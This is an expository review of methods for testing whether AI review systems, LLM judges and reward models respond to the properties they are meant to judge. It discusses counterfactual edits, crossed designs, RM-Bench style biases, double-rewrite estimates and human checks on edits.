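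Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve review systems. Nine were general language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models) with either a generic prompt or one that included a conference's guidelines. One divided the review among several model calls, and two used models trained on peer reviews. For each system, they compared the review of an edited paper with the review of the original. They measured changes in the number of topics related to the research logic that the review discussed, the share of its statements that were positive, and its overall score.

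A responsive system should become more critical after a faulty edit than after a neutral one. No system did so to a statistically significant degree on any of the three measures. To compare the sizes of the effects, Dycke and Gurevych calculated:

*z* = |mean change after faulty edits − mean change after neutral edits| / standard deviation after neutral edits

They averaged this over the three measures. The results ranged from 0.018 to 0.126.

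Even these small values overstate the response. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so random variation alone makes *z* positive. With 391 faulty and 540 neutral versions, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 0.066 standard deviations if the reviews are independent. A system that responded identically to both kinds of edit would then average a *z* of about 0.05, and the twelve systems average 0.057.

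The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate response. Suppose a review system had reacted to 32% of the faults, the rate at which Chen and colleagues' judges reacted to overstated sentences, and that each reaction changed its review by one standard deviation. The average effect would have been 0.32 standard deviations, nearly five standard errors. But the experiment could easily have missed a system that reacted to only 5% or 10% of the faults.

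To check the method, Dycke and Gurevych included an artificial reviewer that had information about each fault. It paraphrased the original review, added a comment on the fault and lowered the score. Its *z* of 1.702 confirms that the measures can detect a reviewer that reports the faults, but this value is inflated compared with an ordinary system's. Because the artificial reviewer only paraphrased, its reviews hardly varied after neutral edits, and *z* is calculated by dividing by that variation. An ordinary system that added the same comment and lowered its score equally would have a smaller *z*, because the rest of its review would vary much more.

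The systems' reviews varied a great deal even when the changes to a paper should have had no effect. For a sample of the papers, Dycke and Gurevych compared the statements in the review of the original with those in the review of a neutrally changed version. The overlap, measured as the number of shared statements divided by the number of distinct statements across both reviews, was between 0.27 and 0.57 depending on the system. The general models ran at temperature zero, so deliberate random sampling does not explain their differences. Faults in the reasoning had no detectable effect beyond that of the neutral changes.

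Still, a review could have mentioned a planted fault without changing any of the three measures. If a review already discusses the soundness of the experiments, one more criticism may not add a new topic, and the overall score may stay the same. Dycke and Gurevych chose to measure average changes instead of looking for comments on the particular fault, reasoning that a reviewer has limited space and may have more serious concerns. This is fair to the systems, but it doesn't show how often they spotted the faults.

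Some of the edits may also have been poor tests. Three researchers in language processing checked 92 of the faulty versions and judged that about 90% had damaged the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed. If one edit in ten was harmless, the measured effect would shrink by about a tenth, which is too little to hide a strong response. A more serious problem is that Dycke and Gurevych cut papers short when they exceeded the length a model could handle well, so the cut may sometimes have removed the fault for models that could handle less text, especially Phi-4.

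The review systems had a harder task than Chen and colleagues' judges, who assessed only a single sentence. A reviewer must find the altered claim among thousands of words and then compare it with results that may be several pages away. Dycke and Gurevych say their experiment cannot distinguish failing to find the relevant information from failing to recognise the faulty reasoning. The verdict is unresponsive in either case, but the remedies differ, since a system that cannot find the claim might do better if it read the paper in smaller pieces. The language models in these systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

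### Changed facts in patient records

Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, tested newer models on another kind of long document. The models recommended cancer treatments instead of judging texts, but a recommendation can likewise be based on the patient's condition or merely repeat the usual treatment for the diagnosis. A model that always proposes a common drug combination for pancreatic cancer will often match the experts' choice, even if it never checks whether the patient has already had that treatment.

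The 224 cases came from tumour boards, meetings at which specialists decide how to treat a patient with cancer. Turk changed one fact in the patient's record and specified in advance how the recommendations should change. For example, certain drugs target HER2, a protein that some breast cancers carry in large amounts. If the record changed from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, those drugs should disappear from the recommendations. A language-model judge compared the recommendations before and after the edit and gave 1 for the correct change, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none.

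The six models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. They responded best when Turk added that an earlier treatment had failed, with average scores from 0.582 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for Grok 4.20. Random changes would rarely have produced such scores, because a model had to change its recommendations in the direction specified beforehand. This is good evidence that the recommendations depended on the patient's treatment history.

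Other changes had less effect. Scores ranged from 0.326 to 0.523 when Turk reversed a biomarker such as HER2, from 0.225 to 0.406 for deleting biomarkers from the record, and from 0.039 to 0.172 for adding or removing a past operation. The same model could therefore respond well to one fact and hardly at all to another, and an average over all the edits would hide this. The edits about failed treatment may have been easier to notice because they inserted a new statement into the record. Turk did not include irrelevant edits, so the scores do not measure how often the models changed their recommendations without good reason.

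Many of the edits behind the surgery results, which Turk describes as a "universal safety blind spot", were faulty. An automatic text replacement might delete the entry for an operation while other notes still described the patient as post-operative. A careful model could reasonably conclude that the entry was missing and keep its recommendation, for which it would score 0. Other edits added a curative operation to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. Three medical professionals checked 49 of the surgery cases, and 29 were medically incoherent according to at least one of them. Scores remained low on the other 20, but that is only about three cases per model.

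The models may have had trouble finding the changed fact, since the records had a median length of about 80,000 characters and the models originally received each one in a single piece. In a further experiment, Turk repeated 100 of the surgery cases with a tool that let the models request one section of the record at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.070 to 0.273, and GPT-5's from 0.065 to 0.235. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 0.050, although it consulted the procedures section about as often as the others.

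For at least some models, part of the original failure therefore seems to have come from difficulty using information in a long record. But the tool also changed the prompt and limited the length of each section, which might have cut off notes that contradicted the edit. Working in smaller pieces also doesn't guarantee success. In Dycke and Gurevych's experiment, the system that divided its review among several model calls had a *z* of 0.040, no better than most of the others.

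Turk's scores also depend on a language-model judge, which may itself have responded to the wrong things. The medical professionals independently scored 100 of the comparisons, and the judge matched their majority score in 69. The averages were closer. For the surgery edits, the professionals averaged 0.09 and the judge averaged 0.10. The scores are therefore a better guide to how a model behaves across many cases than to how it behaves in any single case.

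The choice of judge also affected the comparison between models. GPT-5.4 judged the other five models, and Claude Opus 4.7, which was stricter, judged GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 originally scored 0.309 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.394. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged all six models, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.314 and 0.341. The order of the six models stayed the same.

Turk compared this order with a more conventional score, which mainly measures how many of the experts' recommended treatments a model includes. GPT-5 had the highest conventional score (0.610) but came fourth in responding to changed facts, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest (0.480) and came first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.49, but with only six models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 36% of the time. This is too little evidence to conclude that models which agree more with the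 experts are less responsive, but Turk's data also give no sign that the conventional score could have identified the responsive models.

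## Which combination of interventions would close the gap?

Each of these experiments left open at least one rival explanation of the verdicts. Turk, for instance, made no irrelevant edits for comparison. A combination of tests can rule out such explanations if every judge that does not respond to the object fails at least one of the tests.

### Changing the object and changing a correlate

The most direct test changes the object (soundness) and holds its correlate (polish) fixed. The surface judge fails this test, and so does a constant judge, which calls every argument sound. But a judge can pass by reacting to any edit, as the any-edit judge does. It calls an argument sound when the argument is both sound and polished, or neither.

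The opposite test changes the correlate and holds the object fixed. The surface judge and the any-edit judge fail this test, but the constant judge passes. Of the judges described so far, only the content judge passes both tests, once we subtract its ordinary inconsistency on unedited texts.

It also helps to count an argument as a success only if the judge is right both before and after the relevant edit. The content judge is right both times for 81% of arguments, and the surface and constant judges for none. The any-edit judge is right both times for every polished argument but no rough ones, so it would get a perfect score if the editor started only with polished arguments.

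These tests began with ordinary language-processing systems. CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, includes invariance tests, in which an edit should not change the output, and directional tests, in which it should change the output in a known way. Chen and colleagues credit CheckList with both kinds of test and claim as new only their systematic application to evaluators. Also in 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, groups of test items that differ slightly, usually in ways that change the correct answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton used similar edits to create counterfactually augmented data, in which people revised a text just enough to change its label and a model trained on both versions. A revised film review keeps most of its original words, so a word that merely tends to accompany praise now appears under both labels and no longer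 predicts either.

A language model deciding which edits are relevant might miss the same things the judges miss. Chen and colleagues therefore used one family of models to write the edits, another to check them and a third as judges. Three human annotators made the final decision about relevance without knowing which sentence in a pair was the edit.

### Crossing the two

A judge whose response to soundness depends on polish can still pass both tests. Suppose a strict judge says "sound" only when an argument is both sound and polished. Its only errors are on sound arguments in rough prose, all of which it rejects. These make up 5% of the original collection, so it is right 95% of the time, more often than the surface judge or the content judge. If an editor breaks the reasoning of polished arguments, the strict judge changes its verdict every time. If the editor then changes the polish of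 unsound arguments, its verdict stays the same, so it passes both tests.

A crossed design covers all four combinations of soundness and polish. The table gives the share of arguments in each combination that a judge calls sound.

| Judge | Sound, polished | Sound, rough | Unsound, polished | Unsound, rough | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content judge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | It responds to soundness, equally in polished and rough prose |
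| Surface judge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | It responds to polish and not to soundness |
| Mixed judge (soundness on 60% of arguments, polish on 40%) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | It responds to both, and more to soundness |
| Strict judge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It responds to soundness only in polished prose |
| Any-edit judge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Its response to soundness reverses in rough prose, so a changed verdict is no evidence that it judges soundness |
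| Constant judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | It responds to neither |

The effect of soundness at a given level of polish is the share of sound arguments the judge calls sound, minus the share of unsound arguments it calls sound. For the content judge it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at both levels. For the strict judge it is 1 in polished prose and 0 in rough prose. Averaging the strict judge's effects to 0.5 would make it look much like the mixed judge, whose effect is 0.6 at both levels, so a report should give the effect at each level separately.

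The table's comparison is valid only if the editor changed nothing else. If breaking the reasoning also shortened the arguments, a judge that went by length could produce the content judge's pattern. Crossing every suspected correlate soon requires many combinations, because each one added at two levels doubles the number. Soundness, polish, length and order of presentation, at two levels each, make 16 combinations.

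### RM-Bench as a crossed design

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a crossed test for reward models and illustrates the need for it with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

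The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four domains: chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt comes with a correct and an incorrect response. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so the reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger writer. For chat, Liu and colleagues got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and people checked that the original answer was correct and that the new one contained an error. For code and mathematics, they sampled solutions until they had one right and one wrong, using automatic tests or known answers to tell which was which. For safety, the correct response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming. An uncensored model wrote the harmful responses.

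GPT-4o then rewrote the responses so that each existed in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three comparisons (the easy split), the styles match in three (normal), and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in three (hard).

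A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style would be right on every easy pair, no hard pairs and about half of the normal pairs, for an average of 50%. A reward model that scored responses only on correctness would do equally well on all three splits. The difference between the easy and hard scores therefore measures the effect of style, and its sign shows whether the model favors the more or less elaborate style.

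| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
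| The same, with more training data | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

The first three rows are among the original results. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall accuracy of the nearly 40 reward models tested, and 13 of the best 20 scored below 50% on the hard split. A model that chose answers purely by style would score 0% on that split, so Skywork's 46.6% means that style and correctness influenced its choices about equally on average. Style clearly had more influence in mathematics and code, where Skywork scored 28.4% and 30.7%. Liu and colleagues compare the hard-split scores with the 50% expected from random guessing, rather than with 0%, and conclude that many reward models are closer to models of style preference.

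SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it favoured plainer responses. Ranking the top 20 by the hard split alone would have put it first, although it was less accurate than Skywork when the styles matched.

Answers matched for style can still differ in length. In the chat domain, the detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens (word fragments) when they are correct and 406 when they are wrong, so a preference for brevity helps a little even on normal pairs. The audit by Chen and colleagues, in which surface predictors reached only 54.7% on RM-Bench, used 3,981 pairs. That is exactly three per prompt, so the audit may have covered only style-matched pairs, where surface predictors have the least information to use.

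### Newer scores and what they hide

The last four rows of the table come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models selected. The effect of style shrank with better training and larger models. The normal scores also rose, so these reward models became better at recognising correct responses.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) partially checks the developer's figures on a sample of 500 RM-Bench prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B lost 16.8 points between the normal and hard splits, close to the 15.6 that its developer reports. GPT-6 Astra, prompted as a judge, scored roughly 90% on every split and lost 1.7 points. JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns probabilities and no text, trailed GPT-6 Astra by 13.5 points on the hard pairs but came within about two points of it on ordinary chat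 and safety comparisons.

The original hard scores therefore no longer describe the strongest judges. However, GPT-4o produced the errors in RM-Bench in 2024, and a much stronger model may spot most of them easily. Style can have little influence on a comparison when one response is obviously wrong. GPT-6 Astra's small loss is good evidence about errors of this difficulty, but style might still affect its verdicts when errors are hard for it to detect.

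Overall accuracy hides how much a reward model relies on style. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to list the differences between two responses and set aside superficial ones before it chooses. The paper's main comparison reports 76.1% on RM-Bench for the larger version, broken down by domain but not by style. An older reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 75.4% overall, with 92.1% on the easy split and 54.0% on the hard one, so a score in this range does not show whether the training reduced reliance on style.

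A higher hard score can also mislead. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrained a reward model with some training pairs weighted more heavily and others less. Its hard score rose by 14.2 points, but its easy score fell by 14.0 and its normal score by 1.5. The retraining had weakened or reversed the model's preference for elaborate responses without making it better at finding errors. On harmless requests that sound alarming, its easy score fell from 96.3% to 52.2% while its hard score rose from 74.9% to 89.1%, so it now favoured plainer responses there. Wang and colleagues had chosen the weights to produce roughly this trade-off, using the model's losses on RM-Bench itself, so the benchmark is a poor independent test of the result.

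*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off in existing corrections, which raised hard scores but lowered easy ones. In *SteerRM* (2026), however, suppressing internal features linked to formatting raised the hard scores of six reward models by 3.4 to 10.3 points, while their normal and average scores held up.

A correlate can also work in opposite directions on different items. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct solutions of similar length, then with the same correct solutions expanded from about 171 words to 477. Lengthening the correct solution made an older reward model choose it more often, but made several newer models, from families trained to resist wordiness, choose it less often. The families tested included Skywork-Reward-V2,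 whose scores on RM-Bench still favour elaborate responses. Testing only for a preference for length would have missed the newer models' bias against long correct solutions.

### Removing or replacing what the item must match

Soundness is a property of a single argument, but many objects are relations between two things, such as a claim and its evidence. A judge can pass a crossed test of such a relation by looking at only one of the two. When the scope edit turns "in this basin" into "in all basins", a judge that marks down any claim containing "all" will correctly change its verdict without reading the evidence, whether the prose is polished or rough. Chen and colleagues edited the claims, so their sensitivity rate could include some responses of this kind.

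Replacing the evidence while keeping the claim the same exposes the shortcut. If the new evidence covers every basin, "in all basins" is no longer an overstatement, and the verdict should change. Deleting the evidence is a weaker test, because a judge may respond to something being missing, and because a response may restate what the experimenter deleted, as in Xu and colleagues' mathematics problems.

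### Grading the change

A verdict may move the right way after one edit by chance. Graded edits make this less likely. An editor can write four versions of a claim, each going further beyond the evidence than the last, and a responsive judge should rank them in that order. A judge that gave random scores would order two versions correctly half the time, but four versions only one time in 24.

The required order need not follow one simple preference. Fein and colleagues put hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct and incorrect answers. If *C* is a correct answer, *I* an incorrect one, *U* the added uncertainty and *r* the reward, they expect a reward model that can do the task to satisfy:

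*r*(*C*) ≥ *r*(*C* + *U*) ≥ *r*(*I* + *U*) ≥ *r*(*I*)

A hedge should lower the reward of a correct answer and raise the reward of a wrong one, so a model that always rewards or always penalises hedges will get part of the order wrong. The five reward models' scores depended on correctness, but all five scored the confident wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

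A test can usually require only that scores change in the right direction and order. Requiring them to change in proportion takes a unit. If a marking scheme deducts one point for each false step, three false steps should lower the score three times as much as one. The soundness of a whole argument has no such unit, and a single fatal error may rightly lower the score more than several small ones. A yes-or-no verdict can't change in proportion, so a test of proportion also requires a judge that gives grades.

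### Changing the criterion

A judge can respond to soundness in all these tests and still ignore its instructions. For example, it might keep scoring soundness when asked whether an argument is well organised. To rule this out, an experimenter keeps the item the same and changes the criterion.

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar built groups of four criteria for the same pair of texts: an original, two rewordings with the same meaning, and one that reverses the correct choice. In one set, the texts were two short, true biographies of the same person. One might say that she worked on happiness and the other on management. The criterion gave more weight to one of these facts, and that alone determined which biography was better.

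| Result on 600 groups | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the original criterion | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| Right under all four criteria | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| If right originally, also right after the reversal | 74.0% | 42.9% |
| If right originally, also right after both rewordings | 89.6% | 77.5% |

The fall from 78.3% to 49.8% overstates the problem, because the second figure requires four right answers instead of one. If each answer independently had a 78.3% chance of being right, all four would be right only 38% of the time. The third row is more informative, since a judge that ignored the criterion would always score zero there. Qwen2.5-14B usually followed the reversal, but Llama 3.1 8B failed to follow it more than half the time, even when its original choice was right.

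Many failures came from the order of the biographies. Llama 3.1 8B changed its choice in 94% of cases when Uyar reversed the order. Stricter instructions to follow the criterion made this worse, and Llama then chose the first biography 99% of the time. The same instructions helped Qwen2.5-14B, which got all four criteria right in 67% of groups. When the criterion was an answer key, both models chose the matching answer under all four criteria at least 97% of the time, so they could follow a changed criterion when it was easy to apply. Both are small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the judges in use now, but the experimental design would suit any judge.

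### Comparing judges at the same invariance

Two judges' sensitivity rates are comparable only if their invariance rates are similar. A judge that changes its verdict at random after 90% of all edits has a sensitivity rate of 0.9, but its invariance rate is 0.1 and it cannot distinguish relevant edits from irrelevant ones. Another judge might change its verdict after 10% of relevant edits and 5% of irrelevant ones. Its sensitivity rate is only 0.1, but its changes carry some information about whether an edit is relevant.

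Such differences can come from how a judge turns impressions into verdicts. If a judge gives grades, the experimenter can choose how large a change in grade counts as a changed verdict. Lowering this cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces invariance. Chen and colleagues recommend asking every judge for grades and plotting sensitivity against invariance over a range of cut-offs. One judge is better than another if it is more sensitive at every level of invariance. Medical tests are compared in the same way, by how many cases each detects at the same rate of false alarms.

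Exact matching is often impossible, because a judge that uses only a few distinct grades allows only a few cut-offs. The seven judges that Chen and colleagues compared ended up with invariance rates between 0.906 and 0.979. The match also applies only to the irrelevant edits tested. Chen and colleagues did not test length, so two judges with the same invariance rate might still differ in how strongly they respond to length.

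### How many edits are enough

If a judge changes its verdict after none of 100 relevant edits, its true sensitivity rate could still be slightly above zero. The largest rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no changes solves:

(1 − *R*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives an *R* of about 0.03, so the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the judge responds to fewer than about 3% of such edits. With 25 edits, the limit is about 11%. The same arithmetic applies to irrelevant edits, so a judge that keeps its verdict after all 20 formatting changes may still respond to as many as 14% of such changes.

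To show that a judge responds to relevant edits, an experiment must compare how often its verdicts change after those edits with how often they change when it rereads unedited texts. The content judge changes 18% of its verdicts on rereading. If a judge with that rate changed 30% after relevant edits, the experiment would need about 200 edited and 200 unedited cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A crossed design needs enough items in every combination, because even a large total may include only a few dozen items of one kind, such as sound arguments in rough prose.

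Several edits of one text are not independent evidence either. RM-Bench makes nearly 12,000 comparisons, but they come from 1,327 prompts, and only 129 of these are in the chat domain. With so few prompts, a chat score of 70% could have a standard error as large as four percentage points.

### The least that would support a claim

A claim that a judge responds to soundness should specify which arguments it covers, such as policy arguments of 200 to 500 words in both polished and rough prose. The minimum evidence is then a crossed test, which varies soundness and polish independently, on arguments from that range, with people deciding which edits affect soundness. At each level of polish, those edits should move verdicts in the right direction much more often than rereading an unchanged argument would explain. Changing only the polish should move verdicts little more than rereading does. If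 polish has a larger effect than that, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that soundness is one of the things the judge responds to.

Which other tests are needed depends on what the claim includes. If the object is a relation, such as support by evidence, a test has to replace each side of it. If the size of the score matters, as it does when a reward model is used in training, graded edits are needed. A judge that people will use with many instructions needs a test that changes the criterion, but a reward model trained for one purpose may not.

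By this standard, GPT-6 Astra's results on RM-Bench support the claim that its choices respond to the correctness of GPT-4o's answers, even when those answers differ in length and Markdown formatting. Chen and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that their judges respond to some overstatements in single scientific sentences, but do not establish that the judges compared those sentences with the evidence.

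## How can an intervention give a false answer?

The tests described so far require an editor to change an argument's soundness without changing its polish. But an edit meant to change one property often changes others too. Removing a step from an argument also shortens it, and a language model told to break the reasoning may tidy the prose as well.

The table shows what an experimenter would measure for three of the judges described earlier. Each figure is the share of arguments the judge calls sound before the edit minus the share it calls sound afterwards. The edits that roughen start from polished arguments, and those that polish start from rough ones.

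| What the edit does | Content judge | Mixed judge | Surface judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the reasoning only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Breaks the reasoning and roughens the prose | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Breaks the reasoning and polishes the prose | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 |

If the edits also roughen the prose, the surface judge appears more responsive to soundness than the content judge. If they also polish the prose, the mixed judge appears to have lost two thirds of its response to soundness. More edits of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

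Holding a second property fixed can require another edit. Chen and colleagues limited changes in length to 10%, so they told their rewriting model to compensate for any lost words elsewhere without adding content. Removing a hedge could therefore mean changing the sentence in two places. Their pipeline discarded 24.2% of the candidate pairs before any person saw them, mostly for breaking the length limit.

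Some side effects of an edit are arguably part of the intervention. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal edit as one that sets a single attribute, lets whatever that attribute causes change with it, and keeps everything else fixed. By this definition, an argument that gains a missing step should also get longer. Keeping the length fixed tests the narrower question of whether soundness affects the verdict other than through length. That effect distinguishes the content judge from one that only measures length. The paper calls ideal edits of text intractable and uses a language model's approximations instead.

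### Rewriting a text twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove some of these side effects when measuring how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute such as sentiment or length. If negative film reviews contained more typing errors than positive ones, for example, comparing the average rewards of the two groups would mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of the errors.

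They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each response and told it to change only the attribute. But GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too, whichever attribute it was changing, so comparing the original with the rewrite would have measured the combined effect of both changes.

Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to restore its original value. The first rewrite also corrects typing errors, and the second does not bring them back. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the two rewrites, which differ in the attribute but share the corrections, and leave out the original.

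Let *R*(*y*) be the reward for a response *y*, Re(*y*, 1) a rewrite that has the attribute, and Re(*y*, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. For a response that had the attribute to begin with, the estimated effect is:

*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0))

For a response that lacked it, the estimate is:

*R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

The average over all responses is the estimated effect of the attribute.

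Reber and colleagues tried this on a case where they could be fairly sure of the right answer. Whether a film review starts with a vowel should make almost no difference to its reward. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and got a reward of −7.6. A rewrite that began with "Great" had no errors and got −5.6. When that version was rewritten to begin with "It" again, it still had no errors and got −5.6.

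| Comparison | Calculation | Estimated effect of starting with a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| Original and rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) | −2.0 |
| Return version and rewrite | −5.6 − (−5.6) | 0 |

The single rewrite suggests that the reward model penalises opening vowels, when it was penalising the errors. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as Reber and colleagues added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

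The two methods differ less when the rewriter's unintended changes have little effect on the evaluator. In a test of whether length affects a sentiment classifier, both estimates were close to zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted down as the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data increased. When Reber and colleagues applied the double rewrite to existing reward models, they estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of averages gave. They suggest that the models' apparent preference for length may be mainly an artefact of that comparison.

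### What a second rewrite cannot remove

The proof that the method works makes two assumptions. First, the side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typing error when it makes a review positive as when it makes it negative. Second, the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the attribute and the properties that rewriting never alters, and one for the side changes. The part due to side changes is then the same on average in both versions, so it cancels. Reber and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions to show that the method can work, and don't claim that rewriters generally meet them.

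Some evidence suggests that removing an attribute by rewriting is harder than adding one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models score the quality of rewrites out of ten. When the rewrites came from a simple request, GPT-5-mini gave 9.38 for adding an attribute and 7.97 for removing one, while GPT-4.1-mini gave 9.44 and 8.43. A more guided procedure nearly closed the gap, with scores of 9.60 and 9.32 from GPT-5-mini. The scores don't identify the faults in the poorer rewrites, and both scorers are models, which might miss faults that a person would notice. But if removals go wrong more often than additions, the two probably also differ in their side changes.

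*RATE* includes an appendix example of an unintended change that a second rewrite cannot cancel. A response lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to", and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When the response was rewritten back, the reward rose to 0.109. The double-rewrite method attributes the whole difference to sentiment, although the edit also reversed what the response says about the degree. Both rewrites changed meaning and tone together, so further rewriting would not separate them.

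The other assumption fails for the strict judge, which responds to soundness only in polished prose. In a collection where half the arguments are polished and half are rough, the average effect of soundness on the judge's verdicts is 0.5. If the rewriter polishes everything it rewrites, both versions of every argument are polished, and the double rewrite gives an estimate of 1.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the double rewrite to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Because responding to a feature is not always a mistake, the study also asked people which version was better, with three votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but this figure overstates their bias, since reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon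 and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

Some of the edits still changed more than the intended feature. In the sample pair for length, the shorter answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one recommends at least 30 minutes of daily aerobic exercise, mentions resistance training and the hormone cortisol, and hedges the benefits with "may". A reader might prefer the longer answer for its practical advice, or the shorter one because it doesn't hedge. If the rewriter adds such details and hedging whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, the double rewrite's estimate of the effect of length will include their effect too.

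### Who decides that the correct verdict changed

An edit can also fail by leaving the object unchanged. A responsive judge will then correctly keep its verdict, but the experimenter will record that the judge failed to respond. Someone therefore has to check that each edit changed the object.

Chen and colleagues used separate families of models to write, check and judge the edits, but left the final decision to people because a model might share the judges' blind spots. Three paid annotators independently reviewed all 478 pairs that had passed the automatic checks, with relevant and irrelevant edits mixed together and the two sentences in random order. They saw the evidence but were not told which sentence was the original. For each pair, they decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed, or said they could not tell. They also had to quote any excessive wording.

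Before collecting any answers, Chen and colleagues decided to drop any type of edit with agreement below 0.75. They measured agreement as the share of pairs on which two annotators gave the same answer, averaged over the annotators. They chose this raw agreement over kappa because using kappa would have led them to drop one of their clearest types, changes in register. Annotators gave the same answer on 97.6% of those changes, but the kappa was only 0.324 because nearly every answer was "neither".

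The annotators' overall agreement was 0.852, and they confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to be relevant. If the other 42 really left the claim unchanged, a perfect judge tested on all 288 would have had a sensitivity rate of only about 0.85. The annotators were least likely to confirm edits that restated a single observation as a general fact, confirming only 26 of 45. Their agreement on these edits was also 0.852, as they mostly agreed that the other 19 had not worked.

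Letting a model decide would have biased the result in the other direction. The automatic check that rejected all 12 strength edits in an earlier version would have kept only overstatements that a model could easily detect, so the judges would have looked more sensitive than they were. Selecting edits on which people agree may have a similar but milder effect, since it favours clear overstatements over subtle ones.

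The irrelevant edits needed checking just as much. One type was supposed to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, and the rewriting model did this by adding phrases such as "as is well known" and "in practice". But saying that a finding is well known adds a claim, which the evidence did not support. In 31 of the 46 padded pairs in the first batch (67.4%), a majority of annotators found that one sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. A perfect judge would have changed its verdict on those pairs and scored an invariance rate of about 0.33. An experimenter who trusted the label "padding" would have wrongly concluded that length swayed the judge.

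Three revisions of the instructions failed to stop the model from adding such phrases. A program that checked each edit against a fixed list of them reduced the rate to 5 of 46 pairs (10.9%).

Agreement on the padded pairs did not improve, however, because the annotators still disagreed about edits that added a description, such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator thought that the added description changed the claim in 32 of the 46 pairs, while the other two hardly ever did. This annotator agreed with the others on 87.7% of the main batch, so the disagreement was not due to carelessness. The instructions did not specify whether naming something more precisely changes a claim about it. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit that added length, so their invariance rate does not cover added length.

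### Changes that the scale hides

A judge can register a change and still return the same verdict. Suppose a judge gives whole marks out of ten, and its unrounded assessment of an argument falls from 7.4 to 6.6 when an editor breaks a step. Both round to 7, so the judge appears to have missed the flaw. The opposite error occurs near a rounding boundary, where an irrelevant edit can lower the assessment from 7.6 to 7.4 and change the mark from 8 to 7.

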